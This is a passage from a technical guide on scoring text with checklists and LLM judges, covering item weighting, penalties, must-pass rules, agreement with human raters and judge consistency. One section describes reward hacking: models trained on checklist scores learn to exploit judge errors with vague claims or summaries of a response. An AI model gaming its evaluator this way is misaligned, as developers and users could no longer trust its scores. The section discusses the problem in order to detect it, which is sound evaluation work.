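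| Item | Weight | Sunday email | Saturday email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ask for a Saturday stop? | 5 | No | Yes |
| Does it give two relevant reasons? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it make its request in the first two sentences? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is it polite? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Is it under 120 words? | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Pass rate** | | 80% | 60% |
| **Weighted score** | | 50% | 80% |

The pass rate favours the email that asks for the wrong thing. Importance weights correct this:

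weighted score = total weight of items answered yes / total weight of all items

Equal weights also fail when several items test the same fact. Suppose a checklist for the library summary has one item about the closing date and three that depend on the reopening date. A summary with only the reopening date wrong scores 25%, while one with only the closing date wrong scores 75%. The reopening date counts three times as much, although nobody decided that it should. The evaluator should delete two of the repeated items or divide one item's weight among the three.

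Weighting a checklist requires an extra judgement for every item, and people who agree on all the answers may still disagree about which items matter most. AI researchers weighted 931 items from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding) for one benchmark of research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test Autorubric. If each instruction has its own checklist, people must weight the items in every new one, unless a language model assigns the weights, as in Viswanathan and colleagues' method.

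### Points and penalties

Some faults should cost a text points it has already earned. HealthBench is the best-known benchmark to score responses this way, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) uses the same basic formula:

score = (points for positive items met − penalties for faults present) / total positive points

Suppose the Saturday email also claims that 300 residents signed a petition, which the resident never mentioned, and the checklist deducts 4 points for invented figures. If the weights above are used as points, the email scores 8 out of 10 before the penalty and (8 − 4)/10, or 40%, after it.

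A penalty also keeps an empty email from earning credit for containing no made-up figures, because avoiding the fault earns nothing.

If penalties exceed the points earned, the score falls below zero. Autorubric raises such scores to 0. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, keeps them negative on the grounds that a wrong answer padded with fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one. The choice affects averages too. A system with one perfect response and one at −20% averages 40% if the negative score is kept and 50% if it is raised to 0.

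Judges can also misread penalty items, because "met" means that the text has the fault. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains this over several paragraphs of its prompt. An item that names only the fault is safer, because if it also describes what a good response would have done, the judge may look for that instead.

### Must-pass items

For some requirements no amount of other merit should compensate. An evaluator can make these must-pass items:

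score = 0 if any must-pass item fails; otherwise, the weighted score

If the Saturday request is a must-pass item, the Sunday email scores 0. The evaluator should apply this rule when calculating the score rather than leave it to the judge, because judges in RubricBench sometimes preferred a response that had failed an essential item.

The strictest way to combine the answers is to require a text to pass every item, but small judging errors then add up quickly. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the arithmetic in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good texts pass all ten, even though no single item looks faulty.

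One experiment used reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, with errors planted in some of the reports. On a model-written checklist, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed every item. Allowing one "no" raised the pass rate to 69.4%, while having a model reword the items over three rounds left it at 5.6%. Under the looser rule, however, a report could pass despite failing the most important item. Making only a few essential items mandatory avoids this.

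Asgari and colleagues also show how to find the items that wrongly cause texts to fail. Each failed text carries one unit of blame if it should have passed, or one unit of credit if it should have failed, divided equally among the items it failed. If a correct report fails three items, each item gets a third of a unit of blame. If a flawed report fails only one item, that item gets a full unit of credit, and deleting it would make the report pass. Adding up the shares over a set of labelled texts identifies items with much blame and little credit. The labels need only record whether each text should pass.

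### Using the judge's confidence

A yes/no answer hides how close the judge was to giving the other one. RocketEval, Wei and colleagues' method for small judges, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

item score = probability of "yes" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

The text's score is the average of its item scores. If the judge model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, with the rest on other words, the item scores 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. This number measures the judge's certainty, not how much of the requirement the text meets. Two texts that score 0.52 and 0.48 on the same item differ by a whole item under the pass rate but hardly at all under this rule.

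With Gemma-2-2B as judge, RocketEval agreed with people on 57.9% of response pairs, up from 37.9% when the model wrote an analysis and gave one mark. With Llama-3-8B, agreement rose from 55.6% to 63.8%, close to the 64.7% agreement between people. But RocketEval also added a checklist and separate calls, so these figures don't show how much the probabilities contributed. The method requires a model whose probabilities are accessible.

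Confident answers can still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 12 most confident errors on the health items. The physicians had agreed unanimously on 11 of them, so most were probably real mistakes rather than disputed labels. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, so a second judge would seldom have caught these errors.

### Fitting the score to human marks

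Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can estimate them from texts that people have already marked. Que and colleagues did this for HelloBench with a linear regression:

overall score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the answer to one item, and the regression fits the weights that best reproduce the human scores. Five annotators answered the items for responses from four models, then gave each response an overall score in light of their own answers. The items therefore predict these scores better than they would predict scores given independently.

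A fitted weight doesn't measure importance directly. Wei and colleagues fitted weights to seven checklist items for a question about stress in a pressurised cylinder. The item for using the right radius got a weight of 0.069, about half of an equal share, although they call that step fundamental. Most responses got it right, so the item did little to separate good responses from bad ones. An essential item that every sampled text passed could get almost no weight, and a later text that failed it would then lose almost nothing from its score.

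Fitting is also unreliable when the human marks barely vary. RocketEval therefore blends the fitted prediction with the plain average:

final score = (1 − α) × average item score + α × fitted prediction

The weight α shrinks as the human marks bunch together.

Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, combine fitting with explanations and a measure of uncertainty. Their pipeline has three stages:

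1. A language model answers a checklist that the pipeline creates with CheckEval's method.
2. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, turn the answers into a predicted human score.
3. A method called SHAP calculates how much each answer raised or lowered that prediction, and a separate calculation gives a range that should contain the human score 90% of the time.

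For all four qualities in SummEval, the fitted scores were closer to human scores than either the plain pass rate or a score the judge gave directly. The judges were Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. For coherence, the pass rate was further from human scores than the direct score was.

The comparison favours the fitted scores, because only they were fitted to human marks from the same dataset. Fitting the judge's direct scores to those marks as well would give a fairer baseline and show how much of the gain comes from the checklist and how much from learning where people tend to place their marks. The pipeline can also return a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the prediction is right, but the experiments test only the 90% ranges.

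SHAP also can't show whether the judge answered a question correctly. It might show that the answer to "Is every date correct?" lowered a summary's score by half a point, but someone would still have to check the dates to know whether that answer was right.

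## Measuring agreement with human judgement

An evaluator can check whether a checklist score is trustworthy by having people assess a sample of the same texts and comparing the results. If people answer the same checklist items as the automated judge, the comparison tests only the judge's answers. If they assess the texts without seeing the checklist, it also tests whether the items were the right ones.

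### Designing the comparison

People should judge the texts before they see any automatic result. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, did this when they validated BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business school cases. Three trained annotators read a case and the instructor's solution, wrote their own checklist and used it to grade a model's answer. They saw the automatic checklist and score only after they had finished grading.

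The annotators' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the automatic scores and were within ten percentage points of them 40% of the time. Two annotators' scores were that close to each other 46.7% of the time. Once the annotators saw the automatic grading, they rated it acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of cases, but approving a score is a much easier test than arriving at the same score independently. The sample had only ten answers, and on one of them the annotators' own scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

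The choice of annotators matters as much as the procedure. Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts recheck 367 items from ProfBench, whose tasks require professional knowledge. The non-experts agreed with the expert labels on 64.0% of items (kappa 0.281), while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5% (kappa 0.455). The non-experts' labels would therefore have been a poor standard for testing GPT-5 mini, whose own labels were closer to the experts'. Comparison with non-experts may also make a judge look better than it is. On graded scales, every model that Bavaresco and colleagues tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts, possibly because models and non-experts both rely on surface features.

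When several people judge each text, the evaluator has to decide in advance whose answer counts. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported raw agreement between a model and medical experts, and the median was 83%. In one study, the model agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

The number of texts matters more than the number of items. If the true agreement is around 80%, 100 independent answers estimate it to within about 8 percentage points, and 400 to within about 4. But ten items on each of 40 texts aren't 400 independent answers, because a judge that misreads a text may get several of its items wrong. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) allows for this by calculating its margin of error from repeated random samples of whole submissions rather than single checks.

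The sample should also resemble the texts that the evaluator will later score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 300 samples chosen for their wide spread of scores, and notes that this made agreement look better. Likewise, if the aim is to choose between two good systems, a sample full of bad ones makes the test too easy.

The level at which agreement is measured should match the purpose of the evaluation. System-level agreement matters for choosing between systems, text-level agreement for picking out bad answers, and item-level agreement for telling a developer which requirement a text failed.

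An agreement figure needs a baseline. Agreement between people on the same texts shows how hard the task is. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) puts the model in a group with three people and measures how far its average kappa is from theirs. To show that the checklist helps, the evaluator also needs an overall score from the same judge, given the same source and reference. FineSurE's results looked much less impressive against G-Eval's once G-Eval also had the keyfacts.

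### How human disagreement limits the result

Even a perfect judge can't agree fully with people who disagree with each other. The *reliability* of a set of marks is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the texts, as opposed to error. It is also the correlation to expect between two equally reliable people who mark the same texts. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the people's, the limit is:

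highest expected correlation = √(human reliability × judge reliability)

With a human reliability of 0.5 and a judge reliability of 0.9, this gives √0.45, or about 0.67. A human reliability of 0.5 is realistic. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55 for individual people's ratings of how well models interpreted what someone had said.

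Averaging the marks of several people raises the limit. If one person's marks have a reliability of r, the average over n people has this reliability:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table applies both formulas to people with an individual reliability of 0.5 and a judge with a reliability of 0.9.

| People per text | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
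|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Going from one person to three raises the limit by 0.15, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.04.

A study of spoken-language tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), shows that the formulas work in practice. For fluency, one trained rater had a reliability of 0.371, and the average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. The first formula predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, between a single rater and that average. The measured correlation was 0.62.

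A perfect scorer could reach √0.979, or about 0.99, on the same data. Matching a typical human rater is therefore a much lower standard, and a judge can exceed it just by being more consistent than that rater. Bavaresco and colleagues used the agreement between single people and the group as an "upper bound", but GPT-4o exceeded it on a set of recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.65.

The limit on correlation with human ratings also depends on how those ratings are grouped before averaging. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which limits the correlation to about 0.30. Averages for whole families of occupations had an estimated reliability of 0.731, which raises the limit to about 0.85. According to the paper, such limits depend on assumptions, and its reliability estimates are uncertain.

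The most doubtful assumption is that people and models make unrelated errors. If both favour a confident tone, their agreement rises without either becoming more accurate. Bavaresco and colleagues also point out this risk. Repeated runs can also make a judge look more reliable than it is, because they don't reveal mistakes that it makes every time. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini gave the same answer on 97.2% of items across eight runs, with a kappa of 0.943, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.581.

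Agreement with human judgement can be low even when the humans agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' marks had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so when the judges disagreed with the annotators, the judges were almost certainly wrong.

### How well judges answer single items

HealthBench, the health benchmark with physician-written checklists, shows how often experts disagree about single items. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes/no answers from 186 physicians, each about one response and one criterion. They also summarise the benchmark's own validation, in which GPT-4.1 as judge had a macro F1 of 0.709. Agreement between the model and the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians.

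In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had two graders, so they agreed about 77.5% of the time. (The benchmark's own agreement range apparently uses a different measure.) But the physicians answered yes 77% of the time, so chance would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36.

Most disagreement between physicians depended on the particular case, and they split most often over borderline responses. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained little of it, since the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in answers. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of that variation but no more than 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so a few badly written criteria weren't the main cause either.

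Supplying missing information may reduce disagreement. Conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording had 2.55 times the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. Pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, which is similar to the raw agreement in HealthBench, but kappa was 0.51, well above the HealthBench estimate. Kappa was higher because yes and no answers were about equally common, which lowered the agreement expected by chance.

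Three other studies from 2026 compared judges with people on yes/no items and also measured agreement among the people:

- Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, used 4,052 combinations of a checklist item and a financial report. Three analysts with about ten years' experience each answered the items, as did GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether chatbot responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour, with 90 responses in all.
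- *BLUEX v2* (2026) had two reviewers apply 200 criteria to answers to Brazilian university entrance exam questions.

| Study | Kappa, judge with people | Kappa, people with each other | Limit for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinResearchBench II* | 0.694 | 0.622 | 0.79 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The last column is the square root of the agreement between people, measured by kappa. This calculation assumes that kappa behaves like a correlation, which is reasonable if everyone says yes about equally often.

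In the financial study, a model agreed with an analyst more often than two analysts agreed with each other. This doesn't prove that the models were more accurate than the analysts, because both analysts' errors lower their agreement, while a more consistent model contributes fewer errors of its own. The figure of 0.694 is also still below the limit of 0.79. On the exam answers, the judge was clearly worse than a second reviewer, and its most common mistake was accepting something people had rejected.

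Luan and colleagues also report 98.67% agreement between the models and the analysts, but only on the 2,867 items where the three models were unanimous and the three analysts were too. This leaves out 29% of the sample, including all the items that people found hard to judge. On the full sample, the majority judgement of the models matched that of the analysts on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81.

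Tkachenko and colleagues ran a larger test of the judge they use in Rubricon, on over 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion from ProfBench. Four models each judged the pairs with two different prompts, and kappa with the expert labels ranged only from 0.533 to 0.582. GPT-5 mini did about as well as much larger models. But the test didn't measure how well two experts agree with each other, so a kappa of 0.58 could be close to that level of agreement or far below it.

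### Does a checklist beat an overall score?

A judge that answers checklist items well may give equally good verdicts without the checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* on 885 pairs of responses from LLMBar and 250 single responses from InFoBench, using GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges.

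GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The basic prompt called for precise yes/no items that covered the instruction. The second prompt added a request to consider what a correct answer might contain. The third called for half as many items as the basic checklist, and the fourth for one and a half times as many. In the fifth method, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own basic checklist. The sixth used the prompt from TICK without its examples.

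The researchers compared three policies: never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only when the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. To measure inconsistency, they had the judge evaluate each case ten times without a checklist. When the judge was comparing two responses, inconsistency was the number of times it chose the less favoured one, so a seven-to-three split scored 3. The judge was given a checklist if this score reached a set threshold. For single responses, the researchers used the spread of the ten marks.

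In pairwise comparisons, using checklists selectively gave a statistically significant gain in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, compared with about two expected by chance. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved significantly with all six kinds of checklist, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges didn't improve significantly with any of them. Judge size doesn't explain these differences.

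Six of the eight judges did worst on pairwise comparisons without a checklist. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, did worst with the self-revised checklist.

On single responses, selective use gave no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. This result is weaker evidence against checklists because the human marks were much noisier than for pairs. LLMBar's annotators agreed over 90% of the time, while InFoBench's experts agreed much less. By the formulas above, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with the average of InFoBench's three experts would be at most 0.79 on the easier tasks and 0.87 on the harder ones. There were also far fewer single responses than pairs, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement. LLMBar also includes pairs designed to mislead judges, where a reminder of what the instruction requires may be especially useful.

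The judges in this study read the checklist and then gave their own verdict. Zhou and Tan instead calculated scores from the checklist answers, using 100 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of responses with known preferences. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 answered them.

| Method | Preferred response scored higher | Scored lower | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues' candidate-based method | 70 | 16 | 14 |

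If a tie counts as half a win, the totals rise to 82.5% and 77%. The difference between the methods is too small to matter with 100 pairs.

Zhou and Tan also applied their version of CheckEval to 100 summaries from SummEval. The Pearson correlations between its pass rates and expert marks were 0.81 for fluency, 0.71 for consistency, 0.69 for coherence and 0.54 for relevance. Despite the high correlation for fluency, the fluency scores differed from the experts' marks by an average of 0.83 points after the researchers converted the pass rates to a scale from 1 to 5.

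Zhou and Tan's tests show that checklist scores follow human judgement, but not that they follow it better than an overall score would, because neither test includes an overall score from GPT-5. Studies that do make this kind of comparison have mixed results. FLASK's skill scores had a small advantage over an overall score, while Nguyen and Ghose found that for coherence a plain pass rate was further from human marks than a direct score. In RubricBench, human-written items helped every judge a great deal, while the judges' own items usually helped only a little. A checklist is therefore worth using for accuracy when it contains requirements the judge would otherwise overlook. If it only repeats what the judge already considers, its main benefit is that it records what the text got wrong.

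### When the score and the human standard share the same units

Agreement can look too high if the automatic score and the human score use the same human-written units. Suppose the reference summary of the library notice leaves out the mobile library, even though the resident asked where to borrow books. People divide the reference into units and check which ones each summary contains, and a model then checks the same units. Both will give full marks to a summary that contains every unit but omits the mobile library. Their scores could correlate perfectly without measuring whether a summary includes what the resident wanted to know.

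This kind of comparison tests whether the model can find units in a text, not whether they are the right units. QAPyramid's best result and FineSurE's results with human keyfacts both have this limitation. Patel and colleagues avoided it by having each annotator write a separate checklist, which makes their correlation of 0.54 more informative than many higher figures.

Using the same judge for both checklists can also inflate the measured agreement. To evaluate Rubricon, Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score eight responses per task against both the generated checklist and the experts' checklist, then compared the two rankings. If GPT-5 mini wrongly marks a fact as present in a response, the error can raise the response's score on both checklists and so increase the correlation. Even with this advantage, Rubricon's average Spearman correlation over four benchmarks was only 0.428,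 though this was the highest among the six methods tested.

Tkachenko and colleagues also compared Rubricon's scores with human preferences on RubricBench's deliberately hard pairs. They excluded the 49% of comparisons in which the two scores differed by 0.10 or less. In the rest, people preferred the higher-scoring response 59.8% of the time. Excluding small differences is reasonable if an evaluator would ignore them in practice, but the share excluded should appear next to the accuracy.

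### Why system rankings agree so easily

System-level agreement can hide many wrong answers, especially when there are few systems. With three systems, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being correct. With five, there are only ten pairs, so moving one system up one place changes Kendall's tau by 0.2. Averaging also raises agreement. In the study of 25 models mentioned earlier, correlations between people and judges on single samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, and rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model.

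Hisada and colleagues found that a ranking of models can stay fairly stable while individual verdicts change. They scored 18 models with a machine-translated version of HealthBench and with their Japanese adaptation, which changes details such as emergency numbers, medicines and insurance rules. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.817, which, if there were no ties, means that 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. However, 17.7% of the verdicts on modified items changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same items again.

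Some of these changes matter a great deal to patients. In one case about cough syrup, translating the item and changing only the drug's name would have penalised a correct statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. A developer who looked only at the ranking would not notice this error.

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan and colleagues scored ten systems with 3,687 items on which all three judges agreed, then removed 1,087 items that every system had passed or every system had failed. The system rankings before and after the removal had a Spearman correlation of 1, which was guaranteed because the removed items had added the same amount to every system's total. Removing them could only widen the gap between the best and worst pass rates, which grew from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points.

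Such results would be easier to interpret if papers reported the number of systems, the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order, and the agreement on closely matched pairs.

### When systems learn to pass the checklist

All the agreement figures so far come from systems that hadn't trained on the checklist scores being tested. Developers increasingly use these scores as rewards in training, so a model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. This can lower the judge's agreement with people even if the judge doesn't change.

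Suppose a judge wrongly accepts half of all vague claims that seem to meet a requirement, but always rejects responses that ignore the requirement entirely. If 10% of the failures in the validation sample are vague claims, the judge wrongly accepts only 5% of failures. Training rewards those vague claims, so they become more common. Once they make up 80% of failures, the judge wrongly accepts 40%, and the original validation result understates its error rate.

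Viswanathan and colleagues ran into a simple version of this problem when their model learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response. They added a checklist item to catch this, but an evaluator can only add such an item after noticing the fault.

Tkachenko and colleagues report more encouraging results from HealthBench, where training a model with generated checklists improved its scores on checklists written by physicians. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health conversations, using checklists from either Rubricon or a rival method, RRD, as the reward. They then scored its responses to 500 new conversations against the physicians' checklists, which hadn't been used in training. The model scored 0.739 after training with Rubricon, 20.5% higher than before training, and 0.708 after training with RRD.

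But the same judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave both the training rewards and these test scores. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore had two other models score the final responses again:

| Judge | Trained with Rubricon | Trained with RRD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used in training | 0.739 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.675 | 0.648 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.536 |

All three judges preferred the Rubricon-trained model, so its lead over RRD doesn't depend on any single judge. The training judge gave the highest scores, perhaps because it is lenient or because the models learned to exploit its mistakes. The other two judges' scores for the untrained model would help show which explanation is right, but Tkachenko and colleagues report those judges' scores only for the trained models. No physician read the final responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became more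 useful to patients.

A checklist can also miss damage that training does to qualities the checklist doesn't cover. Patel and colleagues note that a judge that checks only the listed criteria generally won't notice false or unsupported claims outside them. A model could therefore pass more items by writing longer answers that also contain more errors.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judge models with people after training. Three experts assessed each of 100 samples. The best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the experts' majority on overall preference in 75.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. Using the majority verdict of three judge models lowered agreement to 69.2%, although the margin of error was about nine points. The judges were stricter than the experts on individual checklist items. When the experts failed a response on an item, the judges agreed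 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed responses on items that the experts had passed.

For training, a strict judge is probably safer than a lenient one, because the model can learn to repeat any fault the judge wrongly accepts, while a wrongly rejected item mostly slows learning. For ranking models, however, *BLUEX v2* describes its judge's slight leniency as the preferable kind of bias.

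A developer who trains on checklist scores should repeat the human comparison during training, using new responses from the model. At least some of the raters should compare these with responses from before training, without seeing the checklist. If the checklist score keeps rising but raters stop preferring the newer responses, the model is learning to get higher scores from the judge without producing better responses for users.

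## Measuring whether the scores agree with each other

Human judgements are expensive, so evaluators often report how well the automatic scores agree with each other instead. Papers use "agreement" for at least four such comparisons.

| What changes | What stays the same | What low agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Judge, items and texts | The answers are partly random |
| The judge | Items and texts | Judges read the items differently, or some are stricter |
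| The method | Texts and intended quality | The methods measure different things, or measure the same thing imprecisely |
| The dimension | Judge and texts | The judge can tell the qualities apart |

High agreement is reassuring except between dimensions, where it may mean that the judge is giving one score under several names.

### The same judge, run again

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Song and colleagues therefore ran FineSurE and G-Eval three times each on the same summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, and measured the agreement between runs.

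| Dimension | G-Eval | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Completeness | 0.799 | 0.853 |
| Conciseness | 0.759 | 0.908 |

FineSurE was more stable than G-Eval on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, though only barely on faithfulness. Its percentages combine several verdicts, so one changed verdict usually moves the score only a little, whereas G-Eval gives a single mark on a short scale. As in the earlier comparison, the G-Eval figures for completeness and conciseness are its marks for coherence and relevance, which are vaguer qualities and probably harder to mark consistently.

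Yes/no items can be more stable still. For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about codebases five times against checklists written by experts. It gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of the 510 items, all but about four, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. But an answer in this part of the benchmark passes only if it passes every item, so those four items could change the result for as many as four of the 30 answers. Evaluators who use such a strict rule should check the stability of the final result as well as the items.

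A judge that gives the same scores every time can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models running on local hardware scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average. Both models are old and gave each response a single overall score, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current judge answers a checklist.

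*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same problem in stronger models. It tested 21 judges, including frontier models released up to April 2026. Two had a reliability above 0.95 across repeated runs and also a severe bias towards an answer's position in the prompt, which is possible because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

Averaging more runs doesn't help with such errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on five competencies whose scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. Nine of the twelve judges met the study's standard for consistency with one run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses. Lowering it makes the scores more repeatable but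 not more accurate.

Switching to a new version of a judge can change the scores far more than running the same version again. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 in Sunkavalli's study, the same essays scored an average of 133 points lower. A school that switched versions between two year groups would see a large decline even if the students wrote equally well. Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to use one fixed version of the judge and compare only scores from that version.

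### Different judges, the same checklist

Lee and colleagues designed CheckEval partly because judge models gave very different marks on rating scales. In their tests with twelve models, yes/no checklists raised the average agreement between judges of similar capacity by 0.45.

The gain in agreement is unlikely to come only from judges making the same mistakes, since most judges also came closer to human marks. With G-Eval, the average Spearman correlation with human marks on SummEval ranged from 0.18 for Mistral Small to 0.52 for Mistral Large. With CheckEval, the range was 0.41 to 0.55. Mistral Small rose to 0.45, and Mistral Large was again the best, at 0.55. The weaker judges gained most, so the checklist narrowed the gap mainly by helping judges that used the rating scale badly. Some of this improvement may again come from averaging many answers. All twelve models are old, and current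 judges may have less to gain.

In SWE Atlas, three newer judges answered the same expert-written items, for a total of 1,306 item-level judgements.

| Pair of judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 | 0.746 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.739 |

This is good agreement, but well below the 0.983 between repeated runs of Opus 4.5. Changing the judge therefore probably affects the answers much more than rerunning the same judge does, though the two tests used different samples.

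Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement to items that each test one thing and make sense on their own. However, they didn't compare these with broader items, and they had already removed any item that at least two of three experts considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. Removing those items may have raised agreement as much as the narrow wording did.

How closely judges agree also depends on how much the criteria leave to their discretion. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models marked exam answers with a rubric that stated what a good answer contains and how many points each part was worth. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the judges also shared a rubric, but the choice of judge accounted for 16.7% of the variation. The studies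 used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A likely reason for the gap is that the exam rubric included the official answer, which carried nearly all of the rubric's weight. An essay has no official answer, so each judge must decide what counts as good enough.

Correlations don't show such differences in strictness. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human average and the strictest scored them 189 points below it.

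The difference matters whenever a score has to reach a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human scores as correct. Correcting its marks by the average error on 100 human-marked essays reduced that share to 10%, but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Reports that compare judges should therefore give each judge's average score as well as the correlations.

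Even judges that agree in both ranking and strictness may share an error. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, model judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People evidently distinguish long answers from wordy ones more than the models do. A panel of such judges would agree closely and still confuse the two, because adding judges averages out individual errors but not shared ones.

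### Different methods, the same summaries

QAPyramid and the atomic-unit protocol are both meant to measure how much of a reference a summary contains. Zhang and colleagues compared human scores from the two protocols on 50 articles, using the five older summarisation systems that had scores from both. They also compared QAPyramid with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference.

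| Compared with human QAPyramid scores | System-level Kendall | Text-level Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic units, judged by people | 0.800 | 0.435 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.800 | 0.459 |

With five systems, a Kendall correlation of 0.800 means that the two human methods disagreed on the order of one pair out of ten. In the published averages, the two systems in that pair have the same score to two decimal places under at least one of the methods, so the disagreement would hardly matter to anyone choosing a system.

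On single summaries the methods agree much less. The Kendall correlation is 0.435, which would mean, if there were no ties, that they order about 72% of pairs of summaries the same way. Partial credit and more lenient judging in QAPyramid explain some of the disagreement. Chance probably explains more of it than it does for whole systems, because a reference has only about 11 atomic units, so one disputed unit moves the score by nine percentage points. Such differences tend to cancel out over 50 articles. To separate chance from the differences between the protocols, someone would have to repeat one protocol with new questions and new annotators and measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

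The ROUGE-1 row shows that counting matching words agreed with QAPyramid as well as a second careful human protocol did. This suggests that five systems are too few to tell the methods apart and that scores for single summaries are imprecise. It doesn't mean that ROUGE-1 is as good as human judgement.

The high system-level figure may not hold for newer systems either. When a trained model did the matching instead of people, atomic-unit scores had a system-level correlation of 0.800 with QAPyramid for the five older systems. For five general language models, the correlation was only 0.200, and the two methods ranked four of the ten pairs of models in opposite order. The automatic matching may partly explain the lower correlation.

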